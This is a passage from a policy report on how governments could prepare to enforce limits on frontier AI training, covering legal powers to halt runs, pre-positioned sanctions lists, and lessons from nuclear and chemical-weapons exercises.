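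The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with essentially no further preparation. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, concluded that existing powers might achieve some of the goals of a licensing regime, but that a robust one would almost certainly need new legislation. These positions are compatible, because the government can sometimes get a company to comply before the legal argument takes place. It did so in June and could probably do so again. A readiness test should still require a firm legal basis, since an operator with months of computing at stake would have a strong reason to go to court, and a judge could suspend a weakly founded order while the run continued.

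A short statute could provide the missing authority by naming an official who may halt any training run above the limit for a few days, but Congress would have to pass it well in advance. One commenter estimates that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years, while another replies that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. Both could be right, because a frightened Congress can pass a bill quickly, but an agency still needs staff and procedures before it can use the new law. Giving a narrow power to an existing official would avoid some of that delay.

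### Powers in Europe and China

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and it can fine developers that refuse. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone other parts of the act did not change this date, but the EU has been revising the act, so a reviewer should still check the current text.

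These powers concern access to the European market. The act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission has no clear power to halt a training run if its owner does not intend to sell the result in Europe. The process is also slow. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Before restricting a model, the Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip this step in urgent cases. In ten working days, the site with 100,000 chips would get almost halfway through its 29-day run. The route to court is the strongest item on the European checklist, because developers can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU's courts.

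China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar gap, since they cover services offered to the public but not companies and institutes that only develop the technology. The Cybersecurity Law lets the government restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. In practice, the leadership could probably stop a private company's run within hours, because the state owns the electricity grid and the main telecommunications companies, and courts would be unlikely to interfere. But a foreign reviewer would find this power hard to verify, because no published rule on training specifies who can order a stop, what would trigger the order or what evidence it requires. The power also wouldn't help if the Chinese government itself were behind the run, and American powers have the same limitation against a secret American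 government project.

### The UN Security Council

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council act against states once it finds a threat to the peace. The Council can order provisional measures under Article 40, economic sanctions or an interruption of communications under Article 41, and military action under Article 42. All UN members must carry out its binding decisions. The Charter does not limit threats to the peace to armed attacks, and the Council has treated the spread of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists as such a threat, so it could lawfully treat a forbidden training run the same way.

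The UN Security Council can act fairly quickly. It imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and on North Korea five days after its first nuclear test in 2006. That would be soon enough to respond to a training run lasting a month, provided that governments then enforced the measures promptly.

A UN Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. As permanent members, the United States and China could each block action against their own training runs or an ally's. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from votes under Chapter VII. The Council's power therefore meets the first item on the checklist, but it is most useful against a country that neither leading AI power wants to defend. If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can meet, but it can only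 recommend measures.

### Testing a power without a violation

Lawyers can draft most of an order in advance, leaving blanks for the site, the operator and the time. A second group should then look for ways to evade it, as the operator's lawyers would. This review could catch flaws like the one Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, saw in the June letter. He thought it "so badly drafted" that it might not have restricted access through a chatbot at all. For a training run, the second group might ask whether the order also covers a copy of the weights at another site, or a restart under a different company name.

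The next step is to argue the case before retired judges, with experienced lawyers on the operator's side. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) identifies three kinds of legal challenge that American AI rules may face, based on the First Amendment's protection of speech, the procedures agencies must follow, and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees of due process and equal protection. An order to stop a computation would probably be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than an order to withdraw a chatbot, because its purpose is to stop an activity before there is a model anyone could talk to.

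The judges should also see a mock evidence file containing a chip count, power readings and an inspector's statement, to test whether the evidence officials expect to have is enough. In a separate dispute, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February and March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the administrative record behind those actions as "slim". Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down in late August, six months after the first action, ruling that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). An order to halt training could fail in the same way if officials began collecting their reasons only after being sued.

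A mock hearing cannot bind a real court, and American federal courts do not give advisory opinions on hypothetical cases. If the retired judges disagree about whether a statute covers training, the remedy is to amend the statute.

Finally, the test should measure how long approval takes. An organiser could deliver the mock file on a Friday evening, when the responsible minister is travelling, and record when each official signs the order. The time will depend partly on which procedure officials use. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress that "is informed" letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping that sign-off is faster, but it also removes a chance to catch mistakes.

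Suppose that five officials must approve an order and each needs 40 minutes to read the file. They would take three hours and 20 minutes if they read it one after another, but only 40 minutes if they read it at the same time. In June, Anthropic took about four hours and 40 minutes to comply with the written order. If an operator took as long to stop a seven-hour run, the government would have little more than two hours for everything else, enough only if the officials read the file at the same time. Engineers can probably stop a training job faster than they can withdraw a public service, but planners should measure this at a real site before relying on it.

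Officials should also rehearse withdrawing the order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick which criteria he would use to lift the June restrictions, who would decide and when. Lifting them completely took 18 days. If a temporary halt prompted by a false alarm could last that long, officials would hesitate to order one, so the draft order should state when it ends and who can end it sooner.

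## Can sanctions be prepared before a violation happens?

Officials with the power to impose sanctions still have to research whom to name. Companies own one another through holding firms in several countries, and a bank cannot freeze an account unless it connects the account to a name on the list. Governments can do much of this work early by keeping a pre-positioned sanctions list, a set of targets and measures that officials have drafted, checked and approved before any violation. Governments have tried versions of this against Iran and Russia, with mixed results.

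### What an entry contains

Real sanctions lists vary widely in quality. The UK government's *Consolidated List of Financial Sanctions Targets in the UK* (2025) gives 36 alternative spellings for Mohammad Ali Jafari, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, along with his date and place of birth. For Amir Moayyed Alai, it gives a name and one sentence about his work on centrifuges. A bank could check its customers against the first entry fairly reliably, but with the second it might block a namesake or miss Alai.

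The table shows what an entry for AI limits might contain. The target is a made-up company that owns a data centre and rents its chips to developers.

| Field | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Company name in every script it uses, registration number, addresses | Banks block the wrong company |
| Owners and subsidiaries | A holding firm with 60% of the shares, and a subsidiary that buys chips | The subsidiary keeps buying |
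| Evidence file | Chip count, electricity contract, leases showing who trains there | A court annuls the listing |
| Measure | Asset freeze, and a ban on supplying chips, repairs or cloud services | Ministers argue about it during the crisis |
| Exemptions | Staff wages, and a hospital's records on the same servers | Harm to bystanders forces a retreat |
| Allied counterpart | Matching drafts in the EU, the UK and Japan | Money and orders move to an ally's firms |
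| Last review | A date and the reviewer's name | Nobody knows whether the entry is still right |

Before a violation, officials can document a company's identity, ownership and training capacity, but they must leave the evidence of a breach blank because the company has not yet done anything wrong. If the law requires grounds for believing that the target took part in a violation, even detailed ownership records will not meet that requirement.

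### Who would be on a list for AI limits?

Sanctions can interrupt a training run quickly only if they cut off something the run needs continuously. The most useful targets are therefore data-centre operators and cloud resellers, which buy computing capacity and rent it out. If a developer rents its chips, an order to the provider could end the run the same day, as long as the provider complies.

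A developer that owns its chips is much less exposed. Chip suppliers, and the few companies that make the fast memory AI chips need, could refuse new orders, but the installed chips would keep working. Banks could block payments for electricity and wages, but this might take weeks to have an effect. Withdrawing insurance would be slower still. Lenders usually want a data centre to be insured, so a company that lost its cover might eventually default on its loans. These measures would mostly make the next violation harder rather than stop the 29-day run in the earlier examples.

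Most of the suppliers would also be innocent. A sensible list would freeze violators' assets but only forbid suppliers from dealing with the violators. Freezing a memory manufacturer's assets would disrupt lawful AI projects around the world.

### Iran and the snapback of 2025

Governments can go further than drafting sanctions and agree that lifted sanctions will return by default. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with world powers, and Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions in exchange. The resolution included a rule called a snapback. If any participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief.

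Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) describes a "reverse veto", under which any permanent member of the Security Council could block continued sanctions relief for Iran. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran by voting no. A similar rule in MIRI's draft agreement would prevent a country suspected of a violation from vetoing the response to it.

In 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the deal's snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions. Indonesia and Niger, which held the Security Council presidency that August and September, declined to act on the request, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Defies United States on Sanctions Snapback*. An AI agreement with a snapback would need to specify whether a party that has withdrawn can still trigger it.

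France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3), which were still in the deal, set out their concerns in a letter of 8 August 2025, which the UK government published as *Iran nuclear* (2025). On 28 August the E3 (2025) notified the Council, citing "clear factual evidence". They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, but no agreement followed. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions relief failed, with four votes for and nine against, as did a later Russian and Chinese proposal for more time. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, covering 43 people and 78 organisations, according to Iran International's *UN says reinstated Iran sanctions target 43 individuals, 78 entities* (2025).

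The snapback worked as a legal device in the way its designers intended, but the automatic step took a month. A violator that began a 29-day training run on the day of the notice would finish a day before the sanctions returned, and would have had a month to move its money. For AI limits, it would be better to apply temporary measures on the day of the notice and then have the parties decide whether to lift them.

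National governments acted fairly promptly. The EU restored its own sanctions along with the UN's on 29 September, according to Covington's *Reimposition of UN-mandated sanctions against Iran and additional EU and UK sanctions* (2025). Britain restored the 121 UN listings on 1 October. Its national list already covered 78 of them, according to the BVI Financial Services Commission's *Sanctions Circular No. 91* (2025), so the delay left only 43 uncovered. Even Pakistan, which had voted to keep the sanctions relief, cited the restored list in a government order, *SRO No. 1892(I)/2025* (2025).

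Russia and China rejected the whole process, arguing that the E3 had no right to trigger it and that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 expired. Their opposition has severely hampered the UN bodies that should apply the sanctions. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the sanctions committee held no meetings in its first nine months. It considered 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and objected to none. But it did not approve an American update to the sanctions list or the eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel, apparently because Russia and China objected.

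On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the panel monitoring UN sanctions on Iran, though 11 of the 15 Council members supported it, as Nichols reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026). The panel had had no members for a year. By August the dispute had also kept the Council from agreeing on its 2026 committee chairs, the longest such delay in its history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

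Without a panel, outsiders have little independent evidence about compliance. According to VOA, the US government alleges that Russia breached the restored arms embargo by giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026. RUSI's *Snapback* says compliance with UN sanctions was always patchy, including by Russia and China, but considers it a new low for two permanent members to dispute the sanctions' legality. A reverse veto can stop a powerful country from blocking sanctions but cannot make it apply them. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if China or the United States rejected a finding against itself or a friend.

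### Russia in February 2022

American and European officials had several months to prepare for a Russian invasion of Ukraine because US intelligence had warned of one since autumn 2021. Much of what they prepared was ready when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. That day, the United States blocked the large bank VTB and restricted Sberbank, Russia's biggest lender. The Commerce Department also issued export controls, which covered many goods that foreign factories made with American technology. It exempted the 27 EU members and five other countries that had committed to similar controls, which would hardly have been possible without earlier negotiations.

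The strongest measure, the freeze on Russia's central bank reserves, was largely improvised. On Saturday 26 February the United States, the European Commission and several allies announced that they would stop the central bank from using its foreign reserves and cut selected Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments. The Financial Times later reported that the US Treasury was still working through the details that day, until Italy's prime minister, Mario Draghi, called Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen to settle the matter. The ban on dealing with the central bank took effect on Monday and immobilised roughly 300 billion dollars, about half of Russia's reserves. Seven banks lost access to SWIFT, but not until 12 March. Governments exempted most energy payments because Europe depended on Russian gas.

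None of this stopped the invasion, although the White House had said beforehand that the threat of sanctions was meant to deter it. President Putin may have expected a quick victory and a weak response like the one in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. The threat may also have been too vague. Western leaders promised severe costs but did not announce the freeze on Russia's reserves, which turned out to be the largest. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said a month after the invasion that nobody predicting Western sanctions had imagined it. If they had announced the freeze, however, Russia could have moved the money. It is impossible to know whether a clearer threat would have worked, but the case shows that a government can prepare a response well and still fail to deter. A readiness test should therefore be presented only as a measure of the response.

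### A US rule suspended in a trade truce

Companies on an export control list can evade the controls by buying through firms they own. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to close this gap for its Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods, and for a related list of military buyers. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS significantly expands application of export control restricted party lists* (2025) explains that the new Affiliates Rule applied the same restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed ones. Fenwick's *BIS suspends Affiliates Rule* adds that listed companies' stakes counted together, so a company would be covered if one listed firm owned 30% and another 25%.

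This would be valuable for enforcing a compute limit. Blank Rome's *BIS suspends Affiliates Rule* describes the older standard, under which controls generally apply only to the listed company. A listed AI developer could then set up a new subsidiary to buy chips, though a seller who knew the chips were going to the parent would still need a licence. The ownership test covers such a subsidiary without anyone having to list it. It also shifts ownership research to exporters, and Fenwick notes that the rule took effect immediately, when many of them had no ready access to the data. An owner could still avoid the test by cutting its stake to 49%.

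The rule was in force for six weeks before it was suspended. The White House announced the suspension on 1 November 2025, after trade talks with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put it into effect from 10 November. In return, China eased its controls on rare earths and other minerals. The suspension was due to end a year later, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. China simultaneously extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

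As of December 2026, the rule is written and published but not in force. It will return automatically unless someone extends the suspension again, so it works like a small snapback. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one-year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* describes the rule as a possible negotiating instrument, and it worked as one, since Washington got something for suspending it. But a government that had certified its enforcement readiness based on this rule in October 2025 would have been wrong by mid-November. Parties to an AI agreement could reduce this risk by promising not to trade its enforcement measures for unrelated concessions, and by requiring a new readiness test whenever anyone suspends one of those measures.

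### Planning for a Taiwan crisis

Members of Congress have proposed preparing more systematically for a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan. The Deter PRC Aggression Against Taiwan Act, as introduced in the Senate in 2025, would create a task force of officials to identify Chinese targets for sanctions, export controls and other economic measures before any attack. The bill comes close to legally requiring a list of targets prepared in advance. The earlier Taiwan Conflict Deterrence Act relies more on embarrassing Chinese officials. If the president reported a Chinese threat to Taiwan, the Treasury would have to investigate the wealth of senior Chinese officials and publish what it could.

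A few published war games have included sanctions. *The Poison Frog Strategy* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a game in which China seized a small island held by about 500 Taiwanese troops. The US and Taiwanese teams had to persuade the Chinese team to leave without starting a larger war. They found few good options, and sanctions took too long and appeared too weak to change China's decision. In April 2023 the think tank ran a game in which members of the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China had to respond to an invasion of Taiwan. The committee's report the following month recommended negotiating joint sanctions with allies beforehand and announcing the plan publicly.

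These strategy games can help show which threats might influence an opponent, but they did not measure how long it takes to draft a sanctions order or test whether a bank could apply it. The Poison Frog result may also be too pessimistic a guide to enforcing AI limits, because China had already taken the island when the sanctions began. Sanctions on a cloud provider could interrupt a training run before the violator got what it wanted.

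### Leaks, outdated entries and court challenges

If a draft sanctions list leaks, the people on it can withdraw cash, transfer shares to relatives or sign long contracts with suppliers outside the coalition. Officials can limit the damage by giving each agency only the entries it needs and by freezing assets before they publish the names. Leaks are more dangerous for money and model weights, which can be moved within minutes, than for data centres, which stay where they are. Secrecy therefore matters most for financial targets, and governments could tell cloud providers fairly openly what they would have to do.

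Lists also become outdated, and the snapback revived a particularly old one. The UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025) names Qassem Soleimani and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who both died in 2020. Fakhrizadeh's entry still states that Iran refuses to let international inspectors interview him. Bodetti and Caves had warned of such problems in *Stuck in the Past* (2022). Qods Aviation Industries, a drone manufacturer on the list, had changed its name in 2019, and a board member of the renamed company was reportedly attending seminars in Europe. Another listed organisation had transferred assets to one that was not on the list. Listing dead people does little harm, but omitting a successor or a company's new name leaves a gap in the list.

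Regular reviews are the obvious remedy. Suppose that each month 1% of the correct entries on a 400-name list become wrong. Without reviews, about 45 entries would be wrong after a year and about 280 after ten years. A complete review every three months would keep the number to about 12. Such reviews require staff and a procedure that no suspect can block, which the Iran committee lacks.

Weak entries can fail in court. In 2013 the EU's General Court annulled sanctions on Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because the evidence did not justify them. In March 2021 an American judge blocked the Pentagon's decision to list the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had relied partly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI, and on an award to its founder. Many ordinary technology companies would fit that description, so governments preparing entries to enforce AI limits should expect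 the same objection. Preparing early helps because it gives lawyers months to find the weak entries.

Publishing a list might deter a violation by making the penalties clear, or it might provoke one. A company named before it has done anything wrong has less to lose, and its government may retaliate. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran moved to suspend an inspection arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency after the UN sanctions returned. Iran was reacting to actual sanctions rather than a published list, but its response suggests that even justified measures can make a programme harder to monitor. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the triggers and the measures but keep the names secret, so that any developer could work out the penalties for a violation without being accused of one.

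### What a test can measure

The simplest measurement is the number of hours needed to issue the sanctions. The clock should start when officials receive a mock finding of a violation and stop when banks and cloud providers have a machine-readable list. Stopping it at a minister's signature would be too early. After the UN sanctions on Iran returned, Britain needed about three days to add the 121 listings, although the names had been listed before and the E3 had given a month's notice.

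The share of a target's assets that sanctions would freeze is harder to measure, because nobody knows the total. In an exercise, the organisers can know it because they invent the assets. They could put 1,000 fictional accounts into copies of several banks' screening systems and make 50 of them belong to targets or their subsidiaries. If the banks flagged 60 accounts, including 45 of those 50, they would have found 90% of the targets' accounts. But if the five they missed held 40% of the targets' money, the freeze would have caught only 60% of the assets, so the organisers should report both figures.

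The same exercise would count wrong matches. Here 15 of the 60 flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers. Banks can reduce that number by requiring closer matches, but they will then miss more real targets, particularly those whose entries give little detail, like Alai's. The test should also record how long an innocent customer waits to get an account back.

Finally, organisers can check how many allies act on the same day. A target with money in three countries can empty its account in the slowest country as soon as the fastest publishes its list, so the gap between the first and last freeze matters more than the average time to freeze. The EU and Britain restored the UN listings on Iran two days apart. In 2022 the allies had a weekend, with financial markets closed, to prepare their action against Russia's central bank. An exercise that began on a Monday morning would show whether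 they could do the same while markets were open.

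## What do nuclear exercises test, and what do they leave out?

Nuclear regulators and arms inspectors have held exercises for decades, and anyone designing an enforcement test for AI limits could borrow a lot from them. These exercises have covered warning neighbouring countries of an accident, defending a power plant against attackers and inspecting a military site. But none of the best-known exercises required governments to decide that a country had broken its obligations and choose how to respond, a step that took years in Iran's case.

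### Emergency exercises between countries

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted one convention on quickly notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and another on helping the affected country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs "convention exercises", or ConvEx, to check whether governments can meet these duties. According to the IAEA, some of the exercises' targets come directly from the conventions. A country that misses one of those targets is therefore falling short of a legal obligation.

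The IAEA's *EPR exercises and training* describes three levels of exercise. In ConvEx-1, the agency contacts the offices that countries are supposed to staff around the clock and measures how quickly they answer. ConvEx-2 tests one part of the system at a time, such as requesting assistance or forecasting how an accident will develop. Every three to five years, the agency holds ConvEx-3, a full-scale exercise that simulates a severe emergency.

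ConvEx-1 would be the easiest to copy. The body overseeing a compute limit could send an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday to the official in each country who can order a training run to stop, and record when each one replies. The drill would cost little, so organisers could repeat it every month. If an official saw the alert only on arriving at work, a seven-hour run might already be over.

Romania hosted the latest ConvEx-3 exercise on 24 and 25 June 2025. Over 75 countries and 10 international organisations spent 36 hours responding to a simulated release of radioactive material from the Cernavodă power plant, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). Neighbouring Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures. Teams from seven countries practised measuring radiation from the air and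 on the ground, and the organisers added cyber threats and a social media simulator. The OECD's nuclear agency, the NEA, practised surveying governments outside the accident country about their decisions.

The IAEA announced on the closing day that the exercise had demonstrated the strength of international cooperation, although it still had to collect the participants' feedback. Anyone deciding whether to resume frontier AI training after a similar exercise should wait for its evaluation.

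These exercises depend on cooperation from the start. IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014), which covers an earlier exercise in Morocco, explains that the agency asks for a volunteer host at least 18 months before an exercise, and that the host assigns somebody to work on the preparations for a year. In 2013 the participants received a common list of objectives and evaluation questions, but could choose which ones applied to them. Letting them choose makes sense if the purpose is learning, since Jamaica and France have very different duties in a nuclear emergency. But in a test that governments must pass, a weak participant could use that choice to skip the questions it expected to fail.

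A country can also ask the IAEA for an Emergency Preparedness Review (EPREV), in which foreign specialists compare the country's emergency arrangements with the agency's safety standards. These reviews are voluntary, and the host can keep the report confidential.

### Mock attacks on power plants

The IAEA also advises governments on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. Its 2011 recommendations call on operators to test how well their guards and barriers perform, and to do so at least once a year for the most sensitive material, for instance by staging mock attacks. The recommendations do not by themselves bind any government. Countries can request a visit from the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), whose experts examine national rules and inspect sites. IPPAS reports stay confidential unless the host releases them, which helps a government that wants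 frank advice but would tell a rival very little about whether that government can enforce a compute limit.

A 2005 U.S. law (U.S. Code, 2014) requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to evaluate security at the plants it selects at least every three years. Each evaluation must include a force-on-force exercise, in which a mock attacking team tries to get past the plant's guards. The NRC must also report to Congress every year, limit conflicts of interest and make operators correct serious defects.

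The mock attackers imitate the "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers, weapons and tactics that a plant must be able to defeat. A plant can therefore pass without being able to stop a stronger enemy. A test for AI limits would need a similar description that specifies, for instance, whether the violator is a company or a government.

According to a 2026 NRC background paper, inspectors spend two weeks at the plant. In the first, they tour the site, study its defence plan and run tabletop drills to look for weaknesses. They then design the attacks and pass them to the mock attackers, who work out the details and rehearse. In the two weeks before the inspectors return, the operator can object that a scenario is unrealistic or exceeds the design basis threat. In the second week of inspection, the mock attackers and the guards fight with blank ammunition and laser equipment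 that records hits, while another shift of guards protects the plant. Settling objections beforehand is worth copying in tests of AI enforcement, because an agency that had just failed an exercise would be tempted to blame the scenario.

Operators receive advance notice of the exercise for safety reasons and because they need two sets of guards, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The NRC (2013) wrote that the plant knew the date but only the attackers and inspectors knew the target. But under the current procedure, the inspectors give the operator the completed attack plan so that its staff can prepare the simulation. The plan will surprise the guards only if those staff keep it secret, and people at other guarded sites have cheated in such tests. Even without cheating, an exercise on a known date tests guards who have had time to prepare, and they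 may perform better than they would on an ordinary night.

Inspectors score the exercise by what happened to the "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. The exercise is effective if the guards protect the set, marginal if the attackers destroy part of it, and ineffective if they destroy all of it. If something spoils the exercise, such as a mistake by the people controlling it, the result is indeterminate. An AI exercise would need an indeterminate result too, so that officials neither pass nor fail if the computer network fails halfway through.

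The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* says that of 33 exercises in 2025, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The NRC cancelled three more, two because of bad weather and one because Congress had not passed a budget. Eight exercises were ineffective between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year.

After a failure, the inspectors stay until the plant has temporary protection, and the NRC then reviews the operator's plan for a lasting repair. It also rates the underlying deficiency on a scale from green, for very low significance, to red. All eight failures were rated green, which means that the NRC takes no further action once the operator has corrected the problem. This is surprising, because the mock attackers had destroyed enough to damage the core or the fuel. There may be good reasons for the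 rating, but outsiders cannot judge it because the details are secret. Governments that make resumption depend on an exercise should decide in advance what happens after a failure. For instance, they could require a repeat within two months and not raise the limit until then.

The background paper also provides good evidence that exercises are worthwhile. Plants have improved over two decades, yet mock attacks still expose weaknesses that inspectors cannot see in written security plans. For example, after watching exercises, inspectors advised some plants on how their guards could avoid shooting one another. A review of statutes and draft sanctions could miss similar problems between agencies.

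Exercises also need the same people who respond to real emergencies. The NRC suspended its mock attacks from September 2001 to February 2003 because guards and regulators were fully occupied with the heightened alert after the September 11 attacks, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. The IAEA postponed its 2012 exercise because of the Fukushima accident. An AI agency might also have to cancel a test when people most wanted to know whether it was ready, so its previous result should be recent enough to rely on.

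### The dispute over who runs the test

The organisations being tested have often tried to make the tests easier. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Edwin Lyman (2026) of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes that the NRC had tested 57 of 68 American plants by 1998. Of these, 27 (47%) had failed, even though owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. Lyman says the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, which it did that summer. The NRC reversed the decision after some of its staff objected and told the press.

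Lyman estimates that 5 to 10% of plants now fail each year. The official count suggests the lower end of that range. If the NRC carried out about 18 inspections a year over the eight years to 2025, as it did in 2025, at most 6% of those inspections included an ineffective exercise.

In April 2026 the NRC decided to give operators much more control over the exercises (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Operators will help write the scenarios during the current three-year cycle, which ends in 2028. After that, they will run the exercises themselves and the NRC will only observe. The NRC is also dropping labels such as "effective" and "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, an NRC official quoted in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), argues that operators know their plants best and can make the scenarios more realistic. Without the labels, he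 expects both sides to think more about what they can learn and less about who won.

Lyman considers the change legally dubious because Congress wrote the three-yearly inspections into law. He also notes that a similar industry proposal around 2000 left too many chances to bias the exercise in the guards' favour. The NRC's background paper supports this second point. It lists three protections against conflicts of interest: an independent attacking team, standard laser equipment, and scenarios that the regulator develops. None of them applies when the NRC observes an operator's own exercise.

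Groom is probably right that people learn more from unscored exercises, but an official deciding whether training can resume needs a test result. An AI agency could hold frequent unscored drills and let outsiders run a separate, scored test to inform that decision.

### Rehearsed inspections

From 2010 to 2011, the United States and the United Kingdom practised verifying that a nuclear warhead had been dismantled. One team played the host country, which owned the warhead, and another played the monitoring country. The teams disagreed about authentication, which means checking that the measuring equipment works properly and that nobody has tampered with it. The monitors did not expect to justify these checks to anyone. The hosts wanted an equal say in them, because a badly handled check might wrongly suggest that the hosts had broken the treaty.

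According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which draws on a later review by Los Alamos laboratory scientists, the monitors found the hosts' questions intrusive and controlling, while the hosts took the monitors' refusals as a sign that they were not sincere about cooperating. If close allies can lose confidence in each other during an exercise, rivals could easily do so during a real inspection. A similar quarrel could arise over a device that counts FLOP at a data centre. The owner would want to examine the device in case it overcounted, and the inspectors would worry that the owner might alter it. The parties should agree, long before anyone suspects a violation, on who may examine the device.

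A more recent exercise tested whether inspectors could confirm that a site contained no nuclear weapons. On 8 March 2023 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and several partners staged a model inspection at a former Swiss air defence base. Podvig (2023), in *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, reports that the inspectors used two types of radiation measurement to check suspicious objects, with help from satellite images, and concludes that the exercise showed the approach to be workable. It probably did so for the technical procedures, but the host was fully cooperative. Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, and its armed forces provided the site and much of the equipment. Two weeks earlier, Russia had suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, so political agreement to use inspections was weakening even as the methods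 improved. The much larger field exercises of the nuclear-test-ban organisation also rely on a cooperative host.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the strongest right to a short-notice inspection. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member country, and the suspected country cannot veto it. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, trains inspectors for these inspections. In May 2025, 13 of them practised taking samples and preserving evidence among live chemical agents in Slovakia.

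Yet no member requested a challenge inspection between the Chemical Weapons Convention's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's early years but never asked for an inspection. Accusers may fear that a request would expose their intelligence sources, or that inspectors would find nothing and appear to clear the suspect. OPCW teams have investigated chemical weapons in Syria and elsewhere, but under other arrangements. An AI agreement that gave suspects no veto over inspections would therefore not guarantee that members requested them.

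The OPCW also depends on paperwork that many governments have neglected for 28 years. The table shows where its 193 members stood at the end of May 2025.

| What inspectors need from each country | Countries that had arranged it | Countries that had not |
|---|---|---|
| Visas valid for two years, or visa-free entry | 144 | 49 |
| A designated point of entry | 142 | 51 |
| Flight clearance for a special aircraft, or a fast way to get it | 94 | 99 |
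| Radio frequencies for the team, or a fast way to get them | 86 | 107 |

MIRI's draft AI agreement would give a host country 24 hours to admit inspectors, who could lose much of that time waiting for a visa or permission to land. A clerk could find such gaps with a monthly check, without an exercise, and governments could refuse to certify anybody's readiness until the gaps were closed. Keeping experienced staff is harder. The OPCW normally limits its inspectors to seven years in the job, and it has recently begun rehiring former ones to recover some of the lost expertise.

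### Exercises for ministers and negotiators

Politicians rarely take part in these exercises. One exception was Apex Gold, which the US government held at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in January 2016. Ministers and senior officials from 37 countries discussed how they would respond to a fictional threat of nuclear terrorism. Unlike the participants in most exercises, they could commit their governments. But they all wanted to stop the terrorists, and they might have agreed much less if the culprit had been one of the governments taking part, or an ally that some of them wanted to protect.

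Exercises under the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003, come closer to enforcement. Navies, customs officers and lawyers from different countries practise stopping a ship that may be carrying materials for weapons of mass destruction, and they discuss who has the legal authority to board it. This resembles cutting off a violator's chip supply. But the participants have all chosen to help with the interception, and they do not judge one another's compliance.

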